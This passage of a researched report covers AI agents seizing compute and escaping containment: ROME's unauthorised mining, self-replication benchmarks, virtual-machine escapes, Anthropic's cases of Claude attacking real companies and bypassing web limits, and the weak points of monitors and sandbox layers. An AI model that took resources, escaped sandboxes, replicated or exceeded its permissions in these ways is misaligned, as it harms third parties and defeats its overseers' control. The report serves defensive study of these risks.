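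Some press reports claimed more than this evidence supports. Axios wrote that the agent "went rogue and started a side hustle", and noted that neither the researchers nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* said the model had worked out that more computing power would improve its performance. The paper reports no such reasoning by the model, and the claim makes little sense, because mining uses computing power that the agent could have spent on its task.

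Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* was more careful and denied that ROME had made a conscious choice. But it described mining as a way to achieve a high reward, although the reward depended only on the tests. It also said the behaviour did not appear in training, whereas the paper traces it to training episodes. It suggested, as a guess, that ROME learned about mining from its training data, which is plausible.

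### Why many goals might favour taking resources

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, because they would help it reach that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), arguing that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, including staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, more GPUs could help both an agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell shoes.

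A small example shows the mathematical form of the argument. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome with the GPUs it has. If it takes more, it can choose among nine other outcomes instead. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might treat each of the ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite. Taking the GPUs is then the best choice in nine cases out of ten. With n outcomes on the larger side, the share is

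n / (n + 1)

so it approaches 1 as the extra resources open up more options. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues proved general results of this kind in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). In environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to some agents that do not choose optimally.

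The most serious objection is that "most" in the theorems refers to a count of possible goals, and developers do not pick a model's goals at random. If training has taught an agent to prefer finishing its task within the rules, it doesn't matter how many other goals would have favoured taking GPUs. Supporters can reply that training gives developers only loose control over a model's goals. The incidents of 2026 support that claim, but the theorems provide no evidence about training.

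The size of the benefit also matters. An agent with a half-hour programming task and enough computing power gains almost nothing from a second server and risks being shut down if somebody notices. The argument applies better to agents with long, open-ended tasks, and companies increasingly want such agents.

Other critics have argued that language models don't have goals and only imitate text, so a model playing a helpful assistant will behave like one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes this objection and a reply from AI 2027, a forecast of AI development. AI 2027's reply was that imitation was a temporary stage, because companies would go on to train models to complete complex tasks. ROME's reinforcement learning was training of this kind. Such training makes the objection weaker than it was for early chatbots, but doesn't prove that the resulting models pursue resources.

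### Habits that worked in training

A simpler explanation is that training strengthens whatever an agent did in successful attempts, whether or not it helped. ROME's developers started from a standard method called REINFORCE, which changes the model in the direction

reward × gradient of log(probability of the attempt)

The gradient is the change to the model's weights that would make the whole attempt more likely. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, one of which pointlessly scans the network, and then passes every test. This method makes all 50 calls more likely, including the scan. The developers' final method divides an attempt into sections that each end in a tool call and gives more credit to the sections near the end. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

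Chance alone probably can't explain a lasting habit. If a useless call appears equally often in successful and failed attempts, and failures count against it, the effects roughly cancel over many attempts. A better explanation is that training can reward broader habits, such as looking for other machines, installing software and working around a blocked connection, because they help with some tasks. The agent may then do the same things where they are useless or forbidden. OpenAI found a direct example in its research model's training, where an agent earned a reward after giving itself root access to change a clock. Turner, whose theorems support the resource argument, also argued in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become the model's goal.

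An agent that takes GPUs to further a goal should do so mostly when they would help, and should then use them for that goal, whereas an agent acting from habit might take them even when they are useless. Mining cryptocurrency during a programming task fits habit better, though it's hard to see which useful habit would lead to mining. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving agents two versions of a task, only one of which would run faster with extra GPUs.

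If habit is the cause, correcting the training tasks should help. In an assessment of its own models' security incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, but that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't show how often either model took computing power.

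### Tests on a real scheduler

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would start more copies of themselves than they needed. They put 21 models in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster. In one task, the service had too many requests, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The instructions did not mention copies, but the agent had permission to start them. Each model had ten attempts.

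Two extra copies were enough to restore the service. Over ten attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 copies and never more than two in a single attempt. Qwen-2.5-72B started more than two every time, for a total of 66. GPT-4o started more than two only once, but its total was 38, so about 20 of those must have come from that one attempt. All three models restored the service in at least nine of ten attempts, so measuring only success would not have revealed the difference.

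The researchers then told four of the models that they were not allowed to use any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet no longer started any copies, and o4-mini started them in two attempts out of ten, down from nine. The paper says the Claude models complied perfectly, but in its results Claude Sonnet 4 still started copies in all ten attempts. When the researchers added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini started copies in three attempts instead of two. The paper treats this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can override restrictions, but a difference of one attempt in ten could easily be chance.

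In a second task, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service. Claude Sonnet 4 now ran more copies than required in nine of ten attempts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in seven. The instructions had made keeping the service available the agent's "primary mission", so the agents may have started extra copies to follow instructions, even though the behavior looks like self-preservation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since adopted a test of this kind.

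"Self-replication" is also too strong a term for what some of these models did. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, so a new copy on the cluster was another program that called the same model, and no weights moved. The results are better evidence of careless scaling than of escape, though careless scaling can still use up a cluster's computing resources.

### Can a model copy itself to another machine?

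Moving the weights is harder, and most tests measure whether an agent can do it when told to. *RepliBench*, which AISI introduced in 2025, divides the job into obtaining resources, copying the weights out, installing them elsewhere and keeping the new copy running. It has 86 tasks, such as buying computing power from a simulated cloud company. The first five models tested succeeded at many of the parts but did not pose a credible threat.

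AISI reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. These two were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI explains that a model that fails the separate parts of replication probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, recorded success in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task.

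In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told agents to break into a web server with a known type of flaw and install a working model there. The open models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own, so they copied the weights of an open Qwen model instead. The published success rates leave out attempts in which the model refused, so they are higher than the rates a user would have seen.

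| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and copied itself through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine. Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date.

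But the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, stored login details that the agent could reach and enough GPU memory to run the model. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that the main difficulty on the open internet would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Copying is also fairly conspicuous, since it involves moving about 119 GB of weights for the larger Qwen model and then keeping GPUs busy, although companies that work with AI move files like that every day.

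These results don't show that models replicate without instructions. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone.

Criminals have started using agents to take computing resources. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that attackers built to take over exposed AI models, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that thefts of access to AI models have left victims with six-figure cloud bills. An agent found mining cryptocurrency therefore didn't necessarily choose to do so, because someone may have built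 it for that purpose.

An outsider may be able to exploit computing resources by asking an agent to use them on the outsider's behalf. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes an agent in a workplace chat group that used its available GPUs to train a model for someone who had no right to them, in response to a request that looked like ordinary work. In tests with four models, asking an agent to use a resource for the attacker succeeded 62 to 84 percentage points more often than asking it to hand the resource over.

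### Checking the accounts

An operator can look for unauthorised work by comparing what the scheduler recorded with what the hardware did. A cluster with 1,000 GPUs offers 24,000 GPU-hours a day. Suppose the scheduler's ledger shows 21,000 GPU-hours used, while meters that the cluster's administrators can't alter show 21,480. The difference is

21,480 − 21,000 = 480 GPU-hours

which equals 20 GPUs running all day. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for renting one A100, that is worth $480 to $960 a day. It would also be enough to run 20 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single A100.

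The gap may well have a harmless cause. If the ledger leaves out the two minutes that each job takes to start and clean up, and the cluster runs 3,600 jobs a day on four GPUs each, the ledger will miss 480 GPU-hours a day. Operators can often tell the causes apart by watching how the gap changes.

| Possible cause | How the gap would behave |
|---|---|
| Start-up and clean-up time missing from the ledger | Rises and falls with the number of jobs |
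| Tests and repairs outside the scheduler | Matches the maintenance records |
| Jobs that run past midnight and count towards the wrong day | Reverses the next day |
| A crashed job that left programs running | Stays on the same GPUs until somebody stops them |
| A badly calibrated meter | Grows in proportion to the load |
| An unauthorised job | Often continues when the other jobs stop |

If the cluster ran only 900 jobs on a Sunday, start-up time would explain 120 GPU-hours of the gap, so a gap that stayed at 480 GPU-hours would need another explanation.

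Normal variation limits how small a theft this check can find. Suppose the gap averages 400 GPU-hours a day, with a standard deviation of about 100. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 700, so a hidden job could use 12 GPUs all day and usually escape notice. Averaging over 30 days reduces the standard deviation to 100/√30, or about 18 GPU-hours, if the days are independent. The same rule would then detect a job that used about 2.3 GPUs all day. However, a job that was already running when the operator measured the usual gap would look normal.

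The check would probably have missed ROME's mining. The agent diverted GPUs that the team had assigned to training, so the ledger could have matched the meters. To find this kind of misuse, an operator has to compare the GPU-hours with the work they produced. If a training run that normally completes 100 steps per 1,000 GPU-hours completes only 90, about a tenth of the computing power may be going elsewhere, though a slow network or a faulty GPU could cause the same drop.

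### Limiting how much an agent can take

A hard quota stops a job from starting once the agent reaches its limit, while a soft quota only sends a warning. Hard quotas sometimes block legitimate work and leave GPUs idle, so teams have a reason to ask for high limits. A hard quota protects the cluster only if the agent's account can't change it.

Spending caps similarly restrict an agent that can rent computers, which could otherwise start as many machines as the company can pay for. But a cap takes effect only after the billing data arrives. An agent that rents 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour spends $2,000 an hour, so if the data is six hours late, the company spends another $12,000 before the cap stops the agent. A limit on the number of machines takes effect immediately because it doesn't depend on billing data.

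Short-lived credentials make a stolen or forgotten login less useful. The leftover key material that helped agents take over OpenAI's cluster would have been useless if it had expired. But a job that an agent has already started can continue after the credential expires, so operators also need to limit how long jobs can run.

Together, these limits put a ceiling on the loss. If an agent has a hard quota of 8 GPUs, a credential that lasts one hour and a limit of four hours per job, its last job must end within five hours. The most it can use is

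8 × (1 + 4) = 40 GPU-hours

compared with 24,000 a day for an agent with the whole cluster. The calculation assumes that the agent can't renew its own credential. The limits also don't control what the agent does with its 8 GPUs, so an outsider could still persuade it to spend all 40 hours on somebody else's work.

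## How well do containers and virtual machines hold a capable agent?

Quotas and expiring credentials limit an agent only while it stays inside its sandbox. Ordinary containers are a weak barrier against an agent that can find software flaws. In August 2026, a security company reported that an agent had also broken out of a conventional virtual machine. The same model did not break out of a minimal virtual machine in a single test. Other incidents that year did not require this skill because someone had left the sandbox connected to the internet.

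### Four kinds of sandbox

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. Programs in an ordinary container make these calls directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel code that handles any allowed type of call could give an agent control of the whole machine. The number of types a sandbox allows is therefore a rough measure of its exposed interface. Docker, the best-known container software, allows 361 by default, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026).

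gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself, and it may make only 84 types of call to the host. An agent would normally have to take over gVisor before it could choose which of those calls to make.

A virtual machine, or guest, has its own complete kernel, so root access inside it gives no direct authority over the host. The guest still depends on the software that simulates its hardware. On Linux, this software is often KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, together with QEMU, a program that imitates disks, network cards, displays and many other devices. In "Firecracker" (2020), Alexandru Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported that QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can make up to 270 different system calls.

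Amazon built Firecracker to replace QEMU for running customers' code in the cloud. It uses KVM but emulates only a few devices, and at the time it had about 50,000 lines of code. *SideKernel* (2026) lists Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services among Firecracker's users, along with E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents.

| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Types of system call allowed or needed | Cost in speed |
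|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | 361, open to the agent's own programs | Very little |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, behind gVisor | 84, open only to gVisor | Slower file and network access |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU and KVM) | KVM and many simulated devices | Up to 270, open only to QEMU | Slow to start, then close to full speed for most calculations |
| Minimal virtual machine (Firecracker) | KVM and a few simulated devices | 55, open only to Firecracker | Starts in a few hundred milliseconds, then much like a full one |

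The slowdown is usually small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reading by 20–40%, while the agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from the model. An agent that compiles large programs would be slowed more. *Sandlock* (2026) warns that gVisor can cause delays and compatibility problems for some build tools.

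Start-up time matters mainly for short jobs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that Firecracker starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If a virtual machine takes 200 milliseconds to start and then runs a 50-millisecond command, the job takes five times as long as the command alone. The same delay adds less than 0.01% to an hour-long job. Start-up speed is therefore a poor reason to keep a long-running agent in an ordinary container.

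Products of the same type can differ a lot. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five sandboxing products with default settings on one server, and checked whether sandboxed programs could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had used. The programs could reach 5 with gVisor and 7 with E2B, which uses Firecracker. They could reach 11 and 12 with two other products built on minimal virtual machines, and 11 with Daytona, the container product. These counts make the virtual machines look worse than they are, because a reachable feature may belong to the guest kernel, and a successful attack on that kernel compromises only the guest. We also can't infer much about ordinary containers from Daytona's result, because Daytona ran its containers with special privileges and no filter on system calls.

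The sandbox also affects what an agent can observe. Of 28 kinds of information about the host, the container revealed 10, gVisor 2 and E2B none. The 10 included the serial numbers of the server's disks, which an agent could use to recognise a machine that it or another agent had run on before.

### What a GPU adds to the interface

Direct use of a GPU removes part of this protection. A program in a container sends its GPU requests to the driver in the host's kernel, nearly all of them through one general-purpose system call whose meaning depends on the driver. A filter that only counts or blocks types of system call therefore can't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. GPU access barely changes the number of allowed calls, but it lets the agent reach a large amount of additional privileged code. gVisor can't imitate a GPU, so it must pass the requests to the same driver, although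 it can refuse kinds it does not recognise.

A virtual machine can instead take over a whole GPU and run the driver in its own kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in the driver then gains control of only that virtual machine. But a GPU can read and write the host's main memory without going through the processor, so the host needs separate hardware to restrict which memory the GPU can reach. In the GPUThor experiments, researchers gained root on the host even with such a restriction turned on. The GPU's firmware also stays in place when the card passes to the next customer. If several virtual machines share one GPU, the host has to run software that divides it among them, and each of them can send requests to that software.

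Most agents can avoid the problem because the model runs on a separate machine and their tools don't need a GPU. An agent that writes GPU kernels needs one for testing, but its terminal can stay in a small virtual machine without a GPU while a separate test server runs the finished code. The operator should give the test server no secrets and no route to the internet, and reset it after each job. With this setup, the agent waits longer for results and can't investigate a slow kernel interactively, which would make some performance work impractical.

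### The GPT-5.6-Cyber tests

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of whether a virtual machine could hold an agent built on GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. CyberInsider names the tester as Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits. He asked the agent to break out of a virtual machine on a Linux development computer and read a particular file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine, including downloading source code and building its own tools. Dinaburg gave it little help beyond restarting the computer when it froze.

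After each success or near-success, Dinaburg made the target harder:

| Sandbox | State of the software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU and KVM | The host lacked a fix for a flaw announced a few weeks earlier | The host froze after about an hour, before the agent had escaped |
| QEMU and KVM | The host had every update that Debian 12, an older version of Linux, offered | The agent escaped |
| QEMU and KVM | Dinaburg had rebuilt QEMU from the latest source code with only the necessary features | The agent escaped |
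| Firecracker | The agent found kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed | The host froze, but the agent did not escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attempt crashed the machine before the escape was complete. Dinaburg had no doubt that a revised version would have worked. In the second round, the agent used flaws whose fixes had not reached Debian 12, including one that nobody had labelled a security problem. In the third, it combined three previously unknown flaws with another that Debian had not yet fixed. It pursued several dead ends first, in a run of about 12 hours.

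The setup favoured the agent in some ways. The agent started on the host, with remote access to the virtual machine, so it could in principle have cheated. Dinaburg accepted this because the virtual machine was likely to crash during the attempts and people could check the final attack afterwards. The host's protections against processor leaks were also turned off. The agent tried to use such a leak but found it too unreliable, so this setting doesn't explain the escapes.

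Trail of Bits reports one attempt at each setup and no repeats. That is enough to show that a conventional virtual machine can fail, but it says little about how often Firecracker would. If an agent makes n independent attempts without escaping, the highest escape rate still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 95% after one failed attempt, about 9.5% after 30, and 1% after 300. Dinaburg thought the agent might have escaped from Firecracker with more time, but considered Firecracker a much harder target. The crash was itself a serious failure, because on a shared server it would have stopped everyone's work.

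Dinaburg recommends running agents in a minimal virtual machine such as Firecracker, choosing an operating system that receives fixes quickly, and disabling any features or network access the agent doesn't need. Operators should also monitor agents, limit how long they run and give each one a fresh environment.

Fast updates are hard to guarantee when a sandbox includes other companies' software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but the fix could take far longer to reach products built on that software. E2B had gone 399 days without changing the version of Firecracker it supplied by default to customers running their own servers. Another product's isolation software was more than 471 days behind. A team could follow the advice to use Firecracker and still run a version with published flaws.

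A separate case in July also involved a flaw that already had a fix. According to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, researchers at Accomplish AI got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. The headline uses "zero-day", which usually means a flaw without a fix, but the article dates the Linux fix to mid-June. The researchers advised people who run the agent on their own computers to restrict which folders it can use. Anthropic had reportedly made its cloud the default place for the agent to run.

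### Sandboxes that were already open

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. The tests used an environment from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open, so Claude did not need to break out of a container or a virtual machine.

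Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total probably includes many runs without an open connection, so this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. Still, it illustrates why a rare mistake in a test environment matters when companies run their tests many thousands of times.

The search had also missed some transcripts. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, and described a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious. Claude could share the misjudgements it was looking for, since the models under review belong to the same family, so METR's independent investigation of the incidents should be a useful check.

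In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran that test from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped only by chance.

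In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because Claude had written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September the company believed that this reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, until the evidence became unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

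OpenAI's models had similar problems in tests run by another organization. AISI told OpenAI in August that models had gone beyond the scope of a security evaluation in 19 cases, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a follow-up that Anthropic published on 9 October, describes four kinds of cases from tests and from its staff's own use of Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or payment, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits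 During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic also stopped giving its internal evaluations live web access.

These actions took place on other people's computers, which Claude reached over a working connection, so better isolation between a sandbox and its host would not have prevented any of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It also restricts network access at both the sandbox and the cluster around it, so an agent that takes over the sandbox is still subject to the cluster's restrictions. High-risk work may reach the web only through a service that stores copies of pages.

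The third change addresses the route the agents took in July, through the package service. OpenAI removed that service from the research sandboxes and is isolating, restricting or replacing others that the sandboxes can still reach. This probably matters more than the move to virtual machines, since root access in a virtual machine had not been enough for the agents to get out.

OpenAI is also adding sensors to its servers, setting tripwires and extending the system that monitors models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the on-call teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. That would be much faster than the response on 19 July.

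Anthropic had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier, a model trained to recognise attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It checks each action the agent proposes. If it detects such an attempt, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk security tests to "more robust isolation", without specifying the type, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The traffic rule was part of wider security work, most of which began before the July disclosures.

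Outside testers now have to run security evaluations without internet access by default, keep access keys outside the sandbox, and verify the configuration before each evaluation. They also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because an unsolvable task can lead an agent to look for a way out. Before the real test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

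Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. That is encouraging, but the company built them after studying such behaviour, and an agent may find a route that doesn't resemble it. Unlike later review, blocking makes the agent wait for each check, and a false alarm ends a legitimate task. Neither company has published figures for how often false alarms do this or for how much research the stricter network rules prevent.

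### When layers multiply protection

OpenAI argues that with several independent controls, a group of agents must "simultaneously circumvent the full suite". Suppose an agent has to get past three layers, and each one fails in 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in one attempt is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. This calculation is often too optimistic about agents, because a more capable agent is better at defeating every layer. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from a strong agent that gets past any given layer 82% of the time, while the other agents do so 2% of the time. Each layer still fails in 10% of attempts overall:

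0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1

But the chance that all three fail is now

0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.055

or about one in 18. An operator who had measured each layer separately, over the same mixture of agents, would underestimate the risk by a factor of 55.

Agents may also be able to save their progress. If every attempt starts from the beginning, an agent needs 1,000 attempts on average to get through three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time. If it can keep its access to each layer while it works on the next, it needs about 30, or ten per layer. The agents at OpenAI did something like this when they left credentials and instructions for one another in the package service. A fresh sandbox for every task prevents this only if the operator also clears or isolates the services that the sandboxes share. *Tracekit Box* sensibly gives each job its own virtual machine and keeps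 credentials outside it.

Layers that look separate may depend on the same component. QEMU and Firecracker are different programs, but both rely on KVM in the host's kernel. In Dinaburg's Firecracker test, the host froze because of kernel flaws. Switching from one program to the other therefore removes many flaws but not the shared ones. Two firewalls are not independent if an attacker can change both with one stolen administrator password. Two network layers can fail together if an engineer copies the same mistaken list of allowed destinations into each.

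Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's attack. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated, and the same reasoning had helped the model justify continuing. A monitor that checked only network traffic would not have depended on that reasoning, but it might have missed other things, such as a harmful command that used no network. The two kinds of monitor therefore complement each other.

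In its benchmark of whether agents can break out of containers, AISI adds a second layer by running each container inside a hardened virtual machine. Operators can test whether layers are independent by assuming that one has failed. They could give an agent root in its virtual machine and check whether the network controls still hold, then give it control of a shared service and check whether that lets it get around them. These tests can't prove that the layers are independent, but they can expose a shared weakness before an agent finds it in ordinary use.

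### Proving that the software holds

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, the small kernel to which researchers added protection against timing channels. Verifying its roughly 10,000 lines of code took 20 person-years, or about one per 500 lines. At that rate, Firecracker's original 50,000 lines would take 100 person-years and QEMU's 1.4 million would take 2,800. These estimates are rough because difficulty depends on more than length, but effort on this scale explains why few companies verified their sandboxes.

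AI models can now write many such proofs, which should make this work take much less effort. Engineers can also save effort by proving something narrower than full correctness, such as that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would not show that the program gives the right answers or that larger inputs are safe.

Even so, narrow proofs could be valuable for sandboxes, because attackers often use memory errors to take over a program. The simulated devices in a minimal virtual machine would be a good place to start, since they are small and handle data that the agent controls. KVM is harder to verify because it belongs to a kernel of tens of millions of lines that changes constantly, and each change can invalidate a proof. Operators could instead run agents on a small verified kernel such as seL4, but they would lose many of Linux's drivers and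 tools.

A kernel proof also normally assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, an assumption that Plundervolt and Rowhammer violate. A proof that no program can write to another's memory doesn't rule out timing leaks unless it explicitly covers them. A verified kernel would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents either, because it would have correctly carried Claude's traffic over a connection that was supposed to be closed.

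Engineers can also check the configuration exhaustively. Given a complete list of firewall rules and services, a program can determine whether any chain of permitted connections leads from a sandbox to the internet. At OpenAI, such a check could have flagged the package service as a possible route before anyone knew it had a flaw, if the engineers had assumed an agent might take it over. The check would have to use the rules in force on the network, since Anthropic and Irregular both believed the connection was closed.

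## Which existing hardware protections help against an untrusted agent?

Secure boot, limits on devices' access to memory, and separate network processors help most, because they protect the operator's machines from the software running on them. Trusted execution environments, which get more attention, mostly protect a guest, such as a rented virtual machine, from whoever operates the host. When the guest is an untrusted agent, the operator is the one who needs protection. Putting the agent inside a trusted execution environment therefore gives the operator little protection and makes it harder to see what the agent is doing.

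| Protection | Protects | From | Value against an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The operator | Anyone who alters the software a machine starts | Blocks altered start-up software, but not attacks on software already running |
| Measured boot and attestation | Whoever checks the report | Anyone who replaces a machine's software | Can show that a server started clean after an agent's job |
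| IOMMU | The host's memory | Devices, and the guests that control them | Essential if an agent controls a whole GPU |
| GPU partitioning | Users who share a GPU | One another | Limits an agent to its share, but some leaks remain |
| Network processor | The operator's network | Software on the host, even with root | Keeps network rules in force if the agent takes over the host |
| Trusted execution environment | The guest | The operator, or anyone who has taken over the host | Hides an agent inside it, but can guard model weights or a monitor from an agent outside |

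### Protecting the operator from the agent

Secure boot checks software before a machine runs it. The hardware holds a public key, which can verify a digital signature but can't create one. When the machine starts, it uses this key to check the signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware checks the next program before starting it, and the checks continue up to the kernel. The kernel can then reject any driver without a valid signature, even if root tries to load it. On an ordinary server, the ability to load such drivers is one of root's most dangerous powers.

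Secure boot checks signatures when the machine starts, so it does not stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the running kernel. An old driver with a known flaw also passes the check unless somebody has revoked its signature. The checks may not cover the firmware in every device, and an agent's changes to that firmware could survive a reinstall of the operating system.

Measured boot records what started instead of refusing it. Each program computes a hash of the next one before starting it, and adds the hash to a register in the TPM, a small security component. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. The toy hash from the log example can illustrate this. Each new value is the last three digits of

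7 × previous value + new measurement

Suppose the register starts at 1, and the firmware, kernel and driver have measurements of 12, 40 and 7. The register holds 19, then 173, then 218. If an agent has altered the kernel so that its measurement is 41, the final value is 225. The altered kernel can't hide the change, because the firmware measured the kernel before it ran.

Attestation lets another computer, the verifier, check the result. The verifier sends a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the register's value. The verifier checks the signature and compares the value with the approved software's value. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old report. An operator could restart a server after each agent's job and return it to the scheduler only if the value in the new report matches the approved one.

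A matching report does not cover what happened after start-up, so it would still match if an agent had since taken over the kernel. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". The signing keys can also be vulnerable. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a flaw that could let a local attacker with elevated privileges falsify a TPM's attestation keys, and recommends a firmware update.

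The verifier may also be talking to a different machine from the one it checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could show the client a genuine server's attestation report while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

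The IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) restricts which parts of main memory a GPU or other device can reach. The kernel or hypervisor gives it a table of the memory each device may use, and it blocks requests for any other address. If an agent's virtual machine controls a whole GPU, the table should list only that virtual machine's memory. This makes it much harder for the agent to reach the host's memory through the GPU, but GPUThor showed that it is still possible.

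A network processor, which is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system, can keep enforcing the operator's firewall rules even after an agent has taken over the host. The rules apply to all traffic that passes through the card, and root access on the server doesn't automatically give access to them.

This works only if the card is set up to distrust the server. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's BlueField cards by default trust the server's administrator, who can install new software on the card. That is reasonable in a company whose administrators are all staff, but it defeats the purpose if the administrator is a customer or an agent that has gained root. NVIDIA offers a zero-trust mode that blocks this access and also stops the server from reading the card's hardware counters.

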